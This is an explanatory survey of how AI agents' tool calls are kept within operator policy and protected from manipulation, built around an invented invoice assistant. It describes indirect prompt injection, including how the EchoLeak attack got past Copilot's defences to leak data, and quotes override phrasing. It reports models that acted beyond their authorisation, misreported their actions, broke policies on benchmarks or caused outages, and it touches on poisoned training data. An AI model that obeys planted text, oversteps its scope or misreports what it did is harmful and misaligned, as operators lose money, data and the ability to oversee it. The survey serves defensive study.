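# Safeguards that keep AI agents' actions within policy and resistant to manipulation

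## How AI agents act and how their actions go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools step by step to complete a task. Agents answer email, fill in forms, update customer records, write and run code, and pay bills. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may have already sent an email or transferred money before anyone notices the mistake. Much of what an agent reads before acting comes from people its owner doesn't know.

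Safeguards for AI agents aim to keep every action within the operator's rules and to stop outsiders from steering the agent through the text it reads. The easiest way to see how either aim can fail is to follow a single action from start to finish.

### From a request to a payment

The model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. It cannot open a mailbox or reach a bank by itself. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the operations that the model's output calls for, and feeds back the results. SC Media, a trade publication for security staff, counts the programming tools Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI among the mainstream harnesses.

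A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take in at one time. The harness puts three things in this window: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the agent, usually describing its job and rules), a description of each available tool, and the user's request. If the model's output contains a tool call, meaning a structured request to run a named operation with named arguments, the harness carries it out.

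In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle for agents they built at Google DeepMind. The harness runs the model on all the input accumulated so far, extracts the tool call from the output, executes it, appends the result to the input and repeats until the agent has used up its budget. Other agents work similarly, though most stop when the model produces an answer without a tool call.

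Consider an invented company whose accounts department runs an invoice assistant. The assistant reads emailed invoices and quotes, looks up purchase orders (the company's own records of what it agreed to buy, and at what price), pays suppliers and writes emails. The company has put three rules in its system prompt, as plain English sentences:

- R1: pay a supplier only to the bank account on file.
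- R2: payments to one supplier above €5,000 in a day need a manager's approval.
- R3: never show one supplier another supplier's quote.

A clerk now types a request to pay the invoice from Halden, a paper supplier, if it matches the order.

1. The harness joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the clerk's sentence, and runs the model on them. The model outputs a call to the email tool with the search term "Halden".
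2. The harness runs the search and appends the email it finds, in full, to the input. The email gives an order number and asks for €1,840.
3. On this longer input the model outputs a call to the purchase-order tool. The harness appends the record, which shows the same amount and Halden's bank account.
4. The model outputs a payment call with three arguments: the supplier, the account and the amount. The harness passes it to the bank, and the money moves.
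5. The harness appends the bank's confirmation. The model outputs a short message to the clerk, and the loop ends.

At step 4 the model produces a line of text and the harness turns it into a payment. Other software could inspect the call first, but this version of the assistant has none. R1 therefore holds only if the model produces the account number on file, given the rule and everything else in its input, including Halden's email. The model retains nothing between steps, so the harness supplies the whole accumulated text every time. This is why a sentence that arrived at step 2 can still affect the payment at step 4.

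### Commands and data in one stream

The model receives the rule about bank accounts and the email from Halden as parts of a single text. Harnesses usually label each part with its source, but the labels are just more text in the same sequence. Models tend to respect them because of training, and nothing in the software enforces them.

Older software had a related problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can guard against that by holding the field to a fixed format. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of an attack on a Microsoft product, point out that free-form language allows no equally strict check. The invoice assistant, for example, could not do its job if it ignored every request in its mail, because an honest invoice is itself a request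 for payment and may contain other legitimate requests, such as "please quote our reference in your reply".

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of what an attacker can do by planting instructions in text that a model retrieves. Most earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues argued that once an application fetches outside text for its model, the line between data and instructions blurs, and processing that text resembles running a stranger's program. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built on GPT-4.

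Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an adversary's instructions. In a direct injection, the adversary types the text into the agent's input. For example, someone with access to the assistant's chat box might tell it to disregard R3 and list every quote it holds. In an indirect injection, the adversary plants the text in material that the agent will read, such as a line in white type at the foot of a PDF invoice that tells the assistant to attach the rival bidders' quotes to its reply. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that an indirect attack may need no user input, as when an agent works through a mailbox unattended.

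In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and wants the model to drop the safeguards its maker trained into it, for example to obtain instructions for a weapon. In an indirect injection, the user is normally the victim, and the agent acts for the attacker with the user's access to files and accounts. Direct injection is harder to classify because the attacker is again the user, and writers draw the boundary in different places. Kurakin and colleagues reserve the term "prompt injection" for text from a third party, while Google's April 2026 report *AI threats in the wild* describes a user jailbreaking a chatbot as a direct injection. For an agent that handles other people's mail, indirect injection matters most, since anyone who can get text to the agent can attempt it.

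Greshake and colleagues listed several ways of doing so. An attacker can email the text, trick a user into copying and pasting it, or leave it on a web page or in a public code repository for a model to retrieve. The attacker can hide the text by putting it in an image, encoding it, or planting only a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The invoice assistant is exposed to emailed attacks because its job is to read what suppliers send, and its address is probably printed on every order.

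### An outsider steers the agent: EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June.

The attacker needed only an employee's email address, not an account at the target organisation. In Reddy and Gujral's reconstruction, the email read like ordinary business correspondence addressed to a person. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a routine question, such as one about a project. Copilot's search then pulled the attacker's email into the same input as the company's internal documents. Copilot followed instructions planted in the email and wrote an answer containing an image link whose web address carried confidential data. The employee's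 software automatically fetched the image to display it, which sent the data to the attacker. Security researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not click on anything.

Microsoft protected Copilot with a classifier that screened incoming text for prompt injections, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy that limited the sites from which images could load. The attack got past all three. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, it could have exposed anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

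Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own, but data could still leak because displaying an answer triggered a network request. An inventory of what an agent can do therefore has to include the side effects that other software produces from the agent's output. The invoice assistant could break R3 the same way, without calling its email tool.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to extract data from an AI system in production, but it was the researchers who found the flaw who extracted the data. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". The record also includes two severity scores out of ten. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 because it judged that the damage reached beyond Copilot and included some loss of integrity. The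 US National Vulnerability Database accepted neither point and gave it 7.5. Both rated the theft of confidential data as high impact and the attack as easy to carry out.

### How common injections are on the web

EchoLeak showed that the attack works against a widely used product, but not how often anyone tries it. For its April 2026 report, Google searched for attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It first looked for well-known phrases, such as variants of "ignore your instructions". Most of the matches came from articles and teaching material about prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model sorted them by apparent intent, and people reviewed what remained.

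Most of the real ones were fairly mild. Some site owners planted pranks that change an assistant's tone, or notes asking it to add context to its summaries. Others wanted assistants to promote their business over competitors. Still others tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a second page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands meant to delete the files on a user's machine. It judged these to be crude and mostly the work of individuals experimenting, and it saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

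The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute count, so the growth may have started from a very small base.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages across 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one page in 100,000. Their broad definition includes notices that protect content or detect bots. A few recurring templates made up most of the injections, and about 70% sat in parts of the page that a browser never displays, such as comments and metadata, where only a machine would read them. They also ran 5,200 controlled trials on 13 models. Compliance with the injected instructions peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell when the page kept its structure.

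Neither study provides much evidence about the invoice assistant's risk. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and most social media, Google's search could find only known phrasings, and no web crawl covers private mailboxes. An attacker who wants a particular company's money can email its accounts department, so they have little reason to post instructions on a public page. Models also resist some injections better than others. Kurakin and colleagues report that by mid-2025 the pre-written injections of early research no longer worked on the newest models, but their own automated attacker, which revises its text after each failure, still succeeded in autumn 2026. Google expects attempts to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use their own agents to cut costs.

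### The agent exceeds its authority unprompted

The invoice assistant can break a rule even when no attacker is involved. Suppose a genuine invoice for €7,000 falls due today, the clerk has asked for prompt payment, and the manager has not answered the request for approval. The model may output the payment call anyway. Screening the mail for hostile instructions would not prevent this, because the mail contains none.

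On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal in an article that Mint also published as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model had done worse than its predecessor on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. It was also less honest about which actions it had and had not taken, which makes it harder for a user to notice when it has acted without permission.

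Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". Developers want agents to be persistent, because a model that gives up at every obstacle is little use, but a persistent model will sometimes treat a missing permission as another obstacle to overcome. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

OpenAI did not give Mint a figure for how often the model overstepped. Figures for the earlier GPT-6 Astra conflict. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got the opposite ranking in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra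 release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards for these runs and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Still, two tests of the same tendency ranked the same two models in opposite order, so a 0% score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other settings. AISI's account of the model's reasoning may be more informative than the rates. In some runs, the model attacked unlisted targets even though its instructions ruled out anything not listed as in scope. Sometimes it concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

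OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports results on professional-work benchmarks and cost, but not on whether the new model stays within its authority more reliably than the one OpenAI withheld.

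## What decision integrity means

An outsider steered the agent in EchoLeak, but the unapproved €7,000 payment broke a rule without anyone steering the agent. A company that runs an invoice assistant wants to prevent both kinds of failure. "Decision integrity" is a convenient name for what the company wants to preserve, though the phrase has no settled technical meaning.

Haynes (2026), in *Decision integrity under attack*, uses the term "decision integrity" when discussing business continuity, the planning that keeps an organisation running through a crisis. He is concerned with attacks that leave every system running but worsen the organisation's decisions.

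In *DICE*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use "decision integrity" more narrowly. They studied Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no and other fixed-format questions about facts supplied by other software. Suppose a machine operator's credential has expired, and an attacker controls the software that copies the expiry date into Jev's input. If the attacker moves the date forward a few days, Jev correctly answers that a person with that date qualifies, and the operator is wrongly approved. The attacker could instead reverse the question, so that Jev answers "yes" to withholding permission and the code treats that "yes" as approval, or reuse a genuine answer from before the record changed. In small synthetic tests, all three changes produced wrong final decisions even though Jev had correctly answered the question it received. Dong and colleagues therefore assess the whole path from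 the source record to the action, and compare the final decision with the correct one under the policy.

### A working definition

An agent's action has decision integrity if it is within policy and no adversary's improper influence produced it.

The policy is the set of rules the operator actually chose, such as R1 to R3. An attacker who can rewrite those rules doesn't need to break them. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that generates a policy from each user's request. The paper treats a policy that an adversary controls as equivalent to no policy, so the model that writes Sapien's policies sees only the user's request and the tool documentation.

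"Improper" is harder to define, because the company wants outsiders to influence the assistant in some ways. Halden's invoice should affect the payment, since it supplies the order number and the amount due. Influence is improper when an outsider's text affects the action in a way the company never agreed to. For example, the text might give the assistant orders, or supply a fact, such as a new bank account, that the company accepts only from its own records.

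The two halves of the definition can fail separately, which gives four cases:

1. *Compliant and unsteered.* Halden's invoice matches the order, and the assistant pays €1,840 to the account on file.
2. *Compliant but steered.* White type at the foot of the invoice tells the assistant to pay today, although the company has thirty days. The assistant pays the right amount to the right account. No rule covers timing, so R1 to R3 all hold, but the company has lost a month's use of its money.
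3. *Out of policy but unsteered.* The assistant pays the €7,000 invoice without the manager's approval.
4. *Out of policy and steered.* A hidden line in an email tells the assistant that Halden has changed banks. The assistant pays the attacker's account and breaks R1.

The third case can happen without an overeager model. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) points out that harnesses shorten or summarise a long history to fit the model's context window, and a rule from early in the task can disappear in the process. The model then chooses its next action without R2 in its input, even though nobody told it to ignore R2.

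A program that correctly checked every payment against R1 to R3 would stop the third and fourth cases but let the second through. A perfect detector of hostile text would stop the second and fourth but miss the third. The company could add a rule about payment dates, but it can't write a rule for every choice someone might want to influence.

### Accuracy, confidentiality and refusal

An agent can make a mistake without losing decision integrity. If the assistant misreads €1,840 as €1,480 and underpays Halden, it has broken none of the three rules and nobody has steered it. An agent can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, as when hidden praise pushes it towards a quote that was the best one anyway. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language models as analysts, similarly defines intelligence as the capacity to reach correct conclusions from evidence,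 and integrity as the property that evidence alone determines the conclusions. It adds that the two are hard to separate afterwards, because people accused of lacking integrity often plead an honest mistake. Similarly, a log of only the assistant's payments wouldn't show whether a wrong payment was a mistake or the result of manipulation.

Confidentiality concerns who may learn something. It overlaps with decision integrity when a rule protects a secret, as R3 does. But a payment to the wrong account may reveal nothing, and a thief who copies the company's mail server breaches confidentiality without the agent deciding anything. Protecting confidentiality can even entrench a failure of integrity because, as Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* notes, encrypting corrupted data locks in the errors.

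Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to protect the invoice assistant, because a payment to a thief looks much like a payment to a supplier. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), by Siu, He and colleagues, makes the general point that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorised it, for what purpose and in what circumstances. Conversely, an agent that faithfully carries out an operator's harmful scheme has decision integrity if the operator's policy allows the scheme, because the definition does not depend on whether the policy is good.

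### Integrity in older computer security

Computer security has treated integrity this way since at least MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report that K. J. Biba wrote for a US Air Force project on secure shared computers. Biba started from the dictionary meaning, in which people credit someone with integrity for consistently following a standard, even one they don't share. A computer system likewise has integrity if its users can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour.

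Biba then considered how someone might "improperly" persuade a system to change its behaviour. A direct attack alters a protected file. In an indirect attack, the system uses data or a program that the attacker has prepared, which Biba compared to eating poisoned food. A hostile line in a supplier's email is an indirect attack in this sense.

Biba's solution was to give every running program and every file an integrity level. Write il(x) for the level of x. Under his strict integrity policy:

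- a program s may read a file o only if il(s) ≤ il(o);
- a program s may modify a file o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

A program can therefore read only at its own level or above, and write only at its own level or below. If information passes from file o₁ through program s into file o₂, the two rules imply il(o₂) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(o₁). The same inequality holds at each further step, so information from a low-integrity file cannot reach a high-integrity one.

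Suppose the company gives its payment records a high level and email from strangers a low one. Under the strict policy, an assistant that can change the payment records may not open Halden's email. Biba's low-water-mark policy would let it open the email, but the assistant's level would then drop to the email's, and it could no longer pay anyone. The MITRE report describes this policy's behavior as "rather disagreeable", since a program can lock itself out of files it needs and has to start over to regain access.

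Biba also described a looser policy, called the ring policy, under which a program may read anything and still write at its own level if it checks what it reads. Someone then has to verify that the program checks properly. The invoice assistant works under a similar arrangement, but no one has verified its checks.

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a model better suited to business. They argued that security research had favoured the military's interest in secrecy over the integrity that companies need. Their paper led to a workshop of 38 specialists that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989) summarises the model.

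One of its main ideas is the well-formed transaction. Users can change trusted data only through a procedure that either takes the records from one valid state to another or leaves them unchanged. Double-entry bookkeeping is the standard example, because a bookkeeper must record both sides of a transaction or neither. Another main idea is separation of duty, which divides a sensitive process among several people. In purchasing, one employee requests the goods, a second issues the order, a third receives the delivery and a fourth authorises payment.

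Clark and Wilson also required every procedure that takes in untrusted data to validate or reject it. This gives outside information a legitimate way in, which the strict integrity policy lacks. The company's payment procedure could take the order number from Halden's email, look up the amount and bank account in the company's own records, and refuse to pay if the invoice did not match. The email could then affect which order the company pays, but not where the money goes.

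Someone still has to certify that such a procedure works as intended, which is generally much harder than having the system enforce a rule, according to NIST's report. That is a reason to use a short, ordinary program for the procedure rather than a language model. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies Clark and Wilson's other idea, dividing duties, to agents with elevated access.

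### Four properties for an agent

In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to define integrity for the whole process from a user's request to its effects. They compare an agent to a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if its output behaves as the original code specifies. Similarly, an agent translates a request into operations, and they want those operations to preserve the user's intent.

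They trace attacks to two sources, untrusted data and untrusted tools, and derive four properties.

Instruction integrity means that every action stems from an instruction by an authenticated user. An agent lacks it if a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent follows an instruction in the email to forward all files to a stranger.

Data-flow integrity concerns the contents of a tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate, but a line planted in a log file makes the agent include passwords in the report. The user asked for the email, but it should not have contained the passwords.

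Judgment integrity means that an agent's assessment stays the same when an adversary adds material irrelevant to the question. For example, a scientific paper contains no commands for the agent reviewing it, but it describes itself as the best work in its field, and the agent gives it a higher score as a result.

Tool integrity means that every piece of software the agent runs performs only its declared functions. An image-generation plugin that secretly copies the user's login keys violates it. This matters most for systems such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose users install "skills" written by strangers. Attackers in the ClawHavoc campaign planted malicious skills in OpenClaw's public collection to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues count over 1,000 malicious skills in one passage and "hundreds" in another.

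Siu and colleagues had already proposed a different set of four properties: the agent pursues authorised objectives, each action serves those objectives, commands come from authenticated sources, and information stays within its permitted boundaries. Qu and colleagues object that this list assumes honest tools and leaves out manipulation of the agent's reasoning. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), which appeared two months after Qu and colleagues' paper, still uses the four properties as its core definition of agent security.

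### Are the four properties sufficient?

Qu and colleagues argue that an agent with all four properties has no unprotected stage. Their argument has six steps:

1. At each step, an agent does one of three things. It reasons about data, constructs an action by choosing a tool and filling in its arguments, or executes the action.
2. An adversary can corrupt the process only by corrupting one of these operations.
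3. Untrusted data can corrupt reasoning by distorting the agent's assessment. Judgment integrity prevents this.
4. Constructing an action can go wrong if the agent chooses a call the user did not intend, which instruction integrity prevents, or fills it with data that should not go there, which data-flow integrity prevents.
5. Execution can go wrong if a tool does something it has not declared. Tool integrity prevents this.
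6. Therefore, if all four properties hold, every path to corruption is closed.

The conclusion follows if steps 3 to 5 list every way to corrupt each operation. Even then, it covers only part of the working definition, because Qu and colleagues judge an action against the user's intent rather than the operator's policy. If the clerk tells the assistant to pay €7,000 without waiting for the manager, the assistant can obey, keep all four properties intact, and still break R2.

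Ambiguous requests can cause harm even without an attacker. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes an agent that responded to a basic diagnostic request by changing firewall settings without authority, shutting down services and causing a complete outage. Each tool call seemed justifiable at the time and stemmed, in some sense, from the user's request, so instruction integrity doesn't clearly rule them out. Qu and colleagues limit their definition of a security violation to failures caused by attacks, and their argument is sound if it covers only those failures. It does not support their broader claim that an agent with all four properties acts in line with the user's original intent.

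Poisoned memory involves an attacker, but the harm may come much later. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how hostile content from a tool can enter an agent's memory and later lead to an unauthorised action. The invoice assistant might save a note that Halden has a new bank account, then treat it a month later as company information. The four properties cover this case if the system keeps a record that the note came from an email, and Qu and colleagues do require labels on sensitive data to persist between sessions. Origin is hard to track when an agent condenses its history. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan warn in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security) that a summary of a compromised conversation will include the injection.

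Tampering in training is a more serious problem for the argument. The same Schneier on Security essay describes attackers who poison a model's training data and exploit the result years later, for example with a trigger phrase. A trigger phrase in a supplier's email is irrelevant added material, so judgment integrity excludes its effect. But if the tampering made the model favour one supplier in every comparison, its answer would be the same with or without the added text, and it would pass the test while serving the attacker. Qu and colleagues also require decisions to follow from "user-aligned objectives", which would exclude such a model. However, the corruption would come from neither of their two sources, so their list is incomplete.

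Judgment integrity limits what an adversary can change, but it doesn't ensure that the original judgment was free of honest error. For example, an agent that gives every paper seven out of ten can't be swayed by boasting, yet its reviews are worthless.

Qu and colleagues count a document's instructions as authorised if the user tells the agent to follow them, as in "follow this recipe", but only within the scope of what the user delegated. That scope can be hard to work out. Suppose the clerk tells the assistant to follow the instructions in Halden's new supplier guide, and page four says to replace the bank account on file. The clerk may have meant only the instructions for formatting order numbers. Under the working definition, the company's policy sets an outer limit, because the clerk can't pass on authority he doesn't have. But if the policy lets the clerk change bank accounts, the assistant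 still has to work out whether he meant to delegate that decision to Halden.

### What existing defences cover

Qu and colleagues rated eleven defences on the four properties. A "full" rating means the design provably enforces the property, and a "partial" rating means it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker could get around.

Six of the defences are for agents in general. PromptArmor and PIA-Detection look for injected instructions in what the agent reads. TaskShield checks each instruction and tool call against the user's goal, while DRIFT plans the permitted calls in advance and has a model review any departure from that plan. Progent checks calls against written rules, and CaMeL keeps untrusted data from determining the agent's actions. The other five protect OpenClaw, mostly by restricting what skills can access, auditing them or scanning for known attacks.

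| Defence | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | partial | partial | partial | none |
| TaskShield, DRIFT | partial | partial | none | none |
| Progent | partial | guaranteed only for rules in its policy | none | none |
| CaMeL | full | full | none | none |
| NemoClaw | none | none | none | partial |
| SafeClaw-R | partial | none | none | partial |
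| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw | partial | partial | partial | partial |

None of the eleven defenses fully enforces all four properties. Three address all four to some degree, but Qu and colleagues consider their mechanisms mainly heuristic and describe SeClaw's coverage as "broad but shallow". CaMeL has the strongest guarantees but does not protect the agent's judgment. PromptArmor gets partial credit for protecting judgment because deleting an injected instruction also removes its effect on the agent's assessment, but it may not delete a boast.

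The ratings come from analysing each design, not from attacking working systems, so they can't show which defence performs best in practice. TaskShield rates no better than partial on any property, but *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites a reported attack success rate of 2.07% and utility of 69.79% for it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. A low rate on one set of attacks isn't a guarantee, and a design that offers a guarantee may be too restrictive to use.

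Combining defences would fill some of the gaps in the table. CaMeL could control which tools an agent calls while a sandbox limited the damage from a deceptive tool. But no defence in the table gets more than a partial rating for judgment, which Qu and colleagues consider the hardest property to enforce. A system can stop a supplier's email from making an agent call the payment tool, but an agent that compares quotes has to read what the suppliers wrote, and that text can influence its choice.

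## Policies: writing rules that a program can check

The invoice assistant's three rules are English sentences in its system prompt, and only the model applies them. For ordinary software to block a forbidden payment, someone must restate each rule as a test that returns "allow" or "deny" for a given tool call. R1 is easy to restate. Testing R2 requires a record of earlier payments, and testing R3 requires knowing where a piece of text came from. Some rules a company might want can't be restated as tests without changing their meaning.

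### How often agents break the rules in their prompts

This work is worth doing only if models don't reliably follow written rules on their own. Much of the evidence comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a long written policy. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline's policy document contains two warnings that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules. The system will therefore carry out a forbidden cancellation if the agent requests it.

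In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on these tasks. The agents had the policy in their prompts, and a program called FORGE blocked any call that broke a formal version of it. Although nobody was attacking the agents, FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials (11%) and 131 of 1,368 retail trials (10%). Agents tried to cancel bookings that didn't qualify, add bags nobody had requested, and change orders without the customer's confirmation.

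Those counts depend on FORGE's rules, which cover only part of the written policy. Both companies' policies also require the agent to make one tool call at a time, which FORGE did not enforce. In the runs without FORGE, agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of airline turns that involved tools and 20.6% of retail ones.

A smaller model did much worse. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested gemma-4-26B, an open model that a company can run on its own machines. It checked only calls that change a record, using 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules. The model broke at least one rule in 66.3% of the airline calls and 30.8% of the retail calls, most often by acting without the customer's confirmation. These rates fall to 36.8% and 13.6% if a single "yes" counts as confirming a whole list of announced changes. NOMOS reports shares of calls, whereas FORGE reports shares of trials, so their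 figures can't be compared directly.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested a group of GPT-4.1 agents that assess the side effects of drugs. One agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying a database of drug labels. Without enforcement, the agents broke this rule in all 15 trials, making 40 unauthorised queries in total, and still gave the correct answer every time. When FORGE blocked the queries, the agents obtained approval, retried and answered correctly in all 15 trials.

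Grading only the answers would have missed all 40 violations. The benchmark's own scoring also misses violations. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, but it still gave 13 of those trials full marks.

### Four kinds of rule

R1 is a rule about a single call. A program can check it by comparing the account number in the payment call with the one on file, without any information about what happened earlier.

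R2 is a rule about the history of the assistant's actions. Suppose the assistant pays Halden €4,000 in the morning and another €4,000 in the afternoon, without a manager's approval.

| Payment | Amount | Is the amount above €5,000? | Day's total including this payment | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | €4,000 | no | €4,000 | allow |
| Afternoon | €4,000 | no | €8,000 | deny without approval |

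Checking each payment's amount separately lets both payments through. The program has to track how much the company has already paid the supplier that day and require approval for any new payment that would bring the total above 5,000. Yu and colleagues observed an agent that read an injected instruction to split up a large transfer, then sent four payments of $10,000 to someone already in the account's payment history. The program checking the agent's calls allowed all four because its rules covered who received the money but not how much they had already received.

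R3 is a rule about data flow. The program often can't determine from the text alone whether an email to Halden contains a rival's price, since "€1,790 per pallet" could be anyone's quote. It needs a record of which documents influenced the email.

A fourth kind of rule needs judgment, such as "pay only reasonable invoices". The company could replace it with a measurable rule, such as "an invoice may exceed the purchase order by at most 2%". A program can check that rule, but it would not catch an invoice for goods that nobody should have ordered. Or the company could have another model judge each invoice, but that model will sometimes be wrong.

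Rules that need judgment may be a minority. *PROBE* (2026) describes a flight-booking test in which ordinary code checks 16 of the 20 policies. During training, a language model helps judge the other four, which concern suggesting round trips, mentioning premium options, obtaining explicit confirmation and revealing internal prices. The test's designers chose the policies, so the proportion may differ in a real company.

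The two approaches can work together. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' examples, a manager's agent asks an employee's personal agent whether the employee is free for a meeting. Fixed rules determine which agents may ask each other questions. A language model then checks whether the answer reveals why the employee is busy. It rejects a draft that mentions medical appointments and dinner with his parents, then accepts one that gives only the times. A cleverly worded answer might still get past the model, but the fixed rules block unauthorised agents regardless of wording.

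### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out the limits of a monitor that follows a program's steps as they happen and can halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor doesn't know what the program would do later. It can enforce a rule only if two conditions hold:

1. Every run that breaks the rule has already broken it after some finite number of steps.
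2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair the breach.

Rules that meet both conditions are called safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. R2 is a safety property because the violation occurs at the moment an unapproved payment takes the day's total above €5,000.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every valid invoice gets paid". The monitor can never detect a violation of this rule, because however long Halden has waited, the assistant might still pay tomorrow. A thirty-day deadline would let the monitor detect the failure on day 31, but blocking tool calls wouldn't get Halden paid. The same limit applies to *Sapien*, which "provides safety" but "not liveness". If an injection causes an agent to abandon its task, the agent makes no forbidden call and Sapien does not intervene. For example,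 a hidden line in an email could convince the invoice assistant that all payments were on hold, and suppliers would go unpaid without any violation of R1 to R3.

Schneider also excluded rules that can't be judged from a single run. On a strict reading, R3 is one of them, because whether an email reveals a rival's quote can depend on what the assistant would have written if the quote had been different. A monitor can enforce a stricter substitute, such as blocking all email to Halden once the assistant has read a rival's quote. This prevents the leak through email but also stops harmless messages. FORGE makes a similar tradeoff by assuming that a model's output may depend on everything in its input.

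A program that examines a whole plan before it runs can do more than a monitor. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks that each tool call has valid arguments, that no possible run breaks the policy, and that the plan can't get stuck partway. This requires the agent to commit to a plan first, but the invoice assistant chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

### Duties, waivers and conflicting rules

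Companies do write rules that require an action. For example, the assistant might have to notify the finance director within an hour of any payment above €5,000. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype that handles such rules. "Deontic" refers to the logic of permission, prohibition and obligation. When AgenticRei permits an action that carries an obligation, it attaches the obligation to the result the agent receives and records a deadline. The agent may still fail to meet the obligation, but the system raises an alert if it misses the deadline.

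Another approach is to make the duty a condition for the next action. In a coding example, FORGE blocks further edits once an agent has changed more than 1,000 lines without a passing security scan. The company could similarly block the next payment until the assistant has sent the notification, but this wouldn't enforce the notification for the last payment because there would be no later payment to block.

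AgenticRei also handles waivers, which release an agent from an obligation, and priorities between rules. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an organisation that bans all exports of regulated data but lets an agent export it with a credential from the compliance office. The policy explicitly ranks the permission above the ban. In FORGE, a denial always overrides a permission, so the policy writer has to put the exception in the rule that denies, as R2 does with the manager's approval. AgenticRei reaches a decision in under 10 milliseconds, although the prototype only simulates checking that a credential is genuine.

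### From a sentence to a tested rule

The first step is to extract the rule. FORGE's translation process breaks a policy document into numbered requirements, each with a single condition, and links every formal rule to the requirement it came from. These links help reveal gaps in the policy, where a requirement has no rule, and any rules the translator made up without a requirement behind them. R2 is short enough to be a single requirement.

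The next step is to map its words to tool arguments and company records, which raises questions that the English sentence leaves open:

- *Payments* should include every tool that can move money, including one that edits a scheduled transfer.
- *One supplier* should mean a supplier number in the company's records, since a firm may invoice under several names.
- *A day* could be a calendar day or any period of 24 hours.
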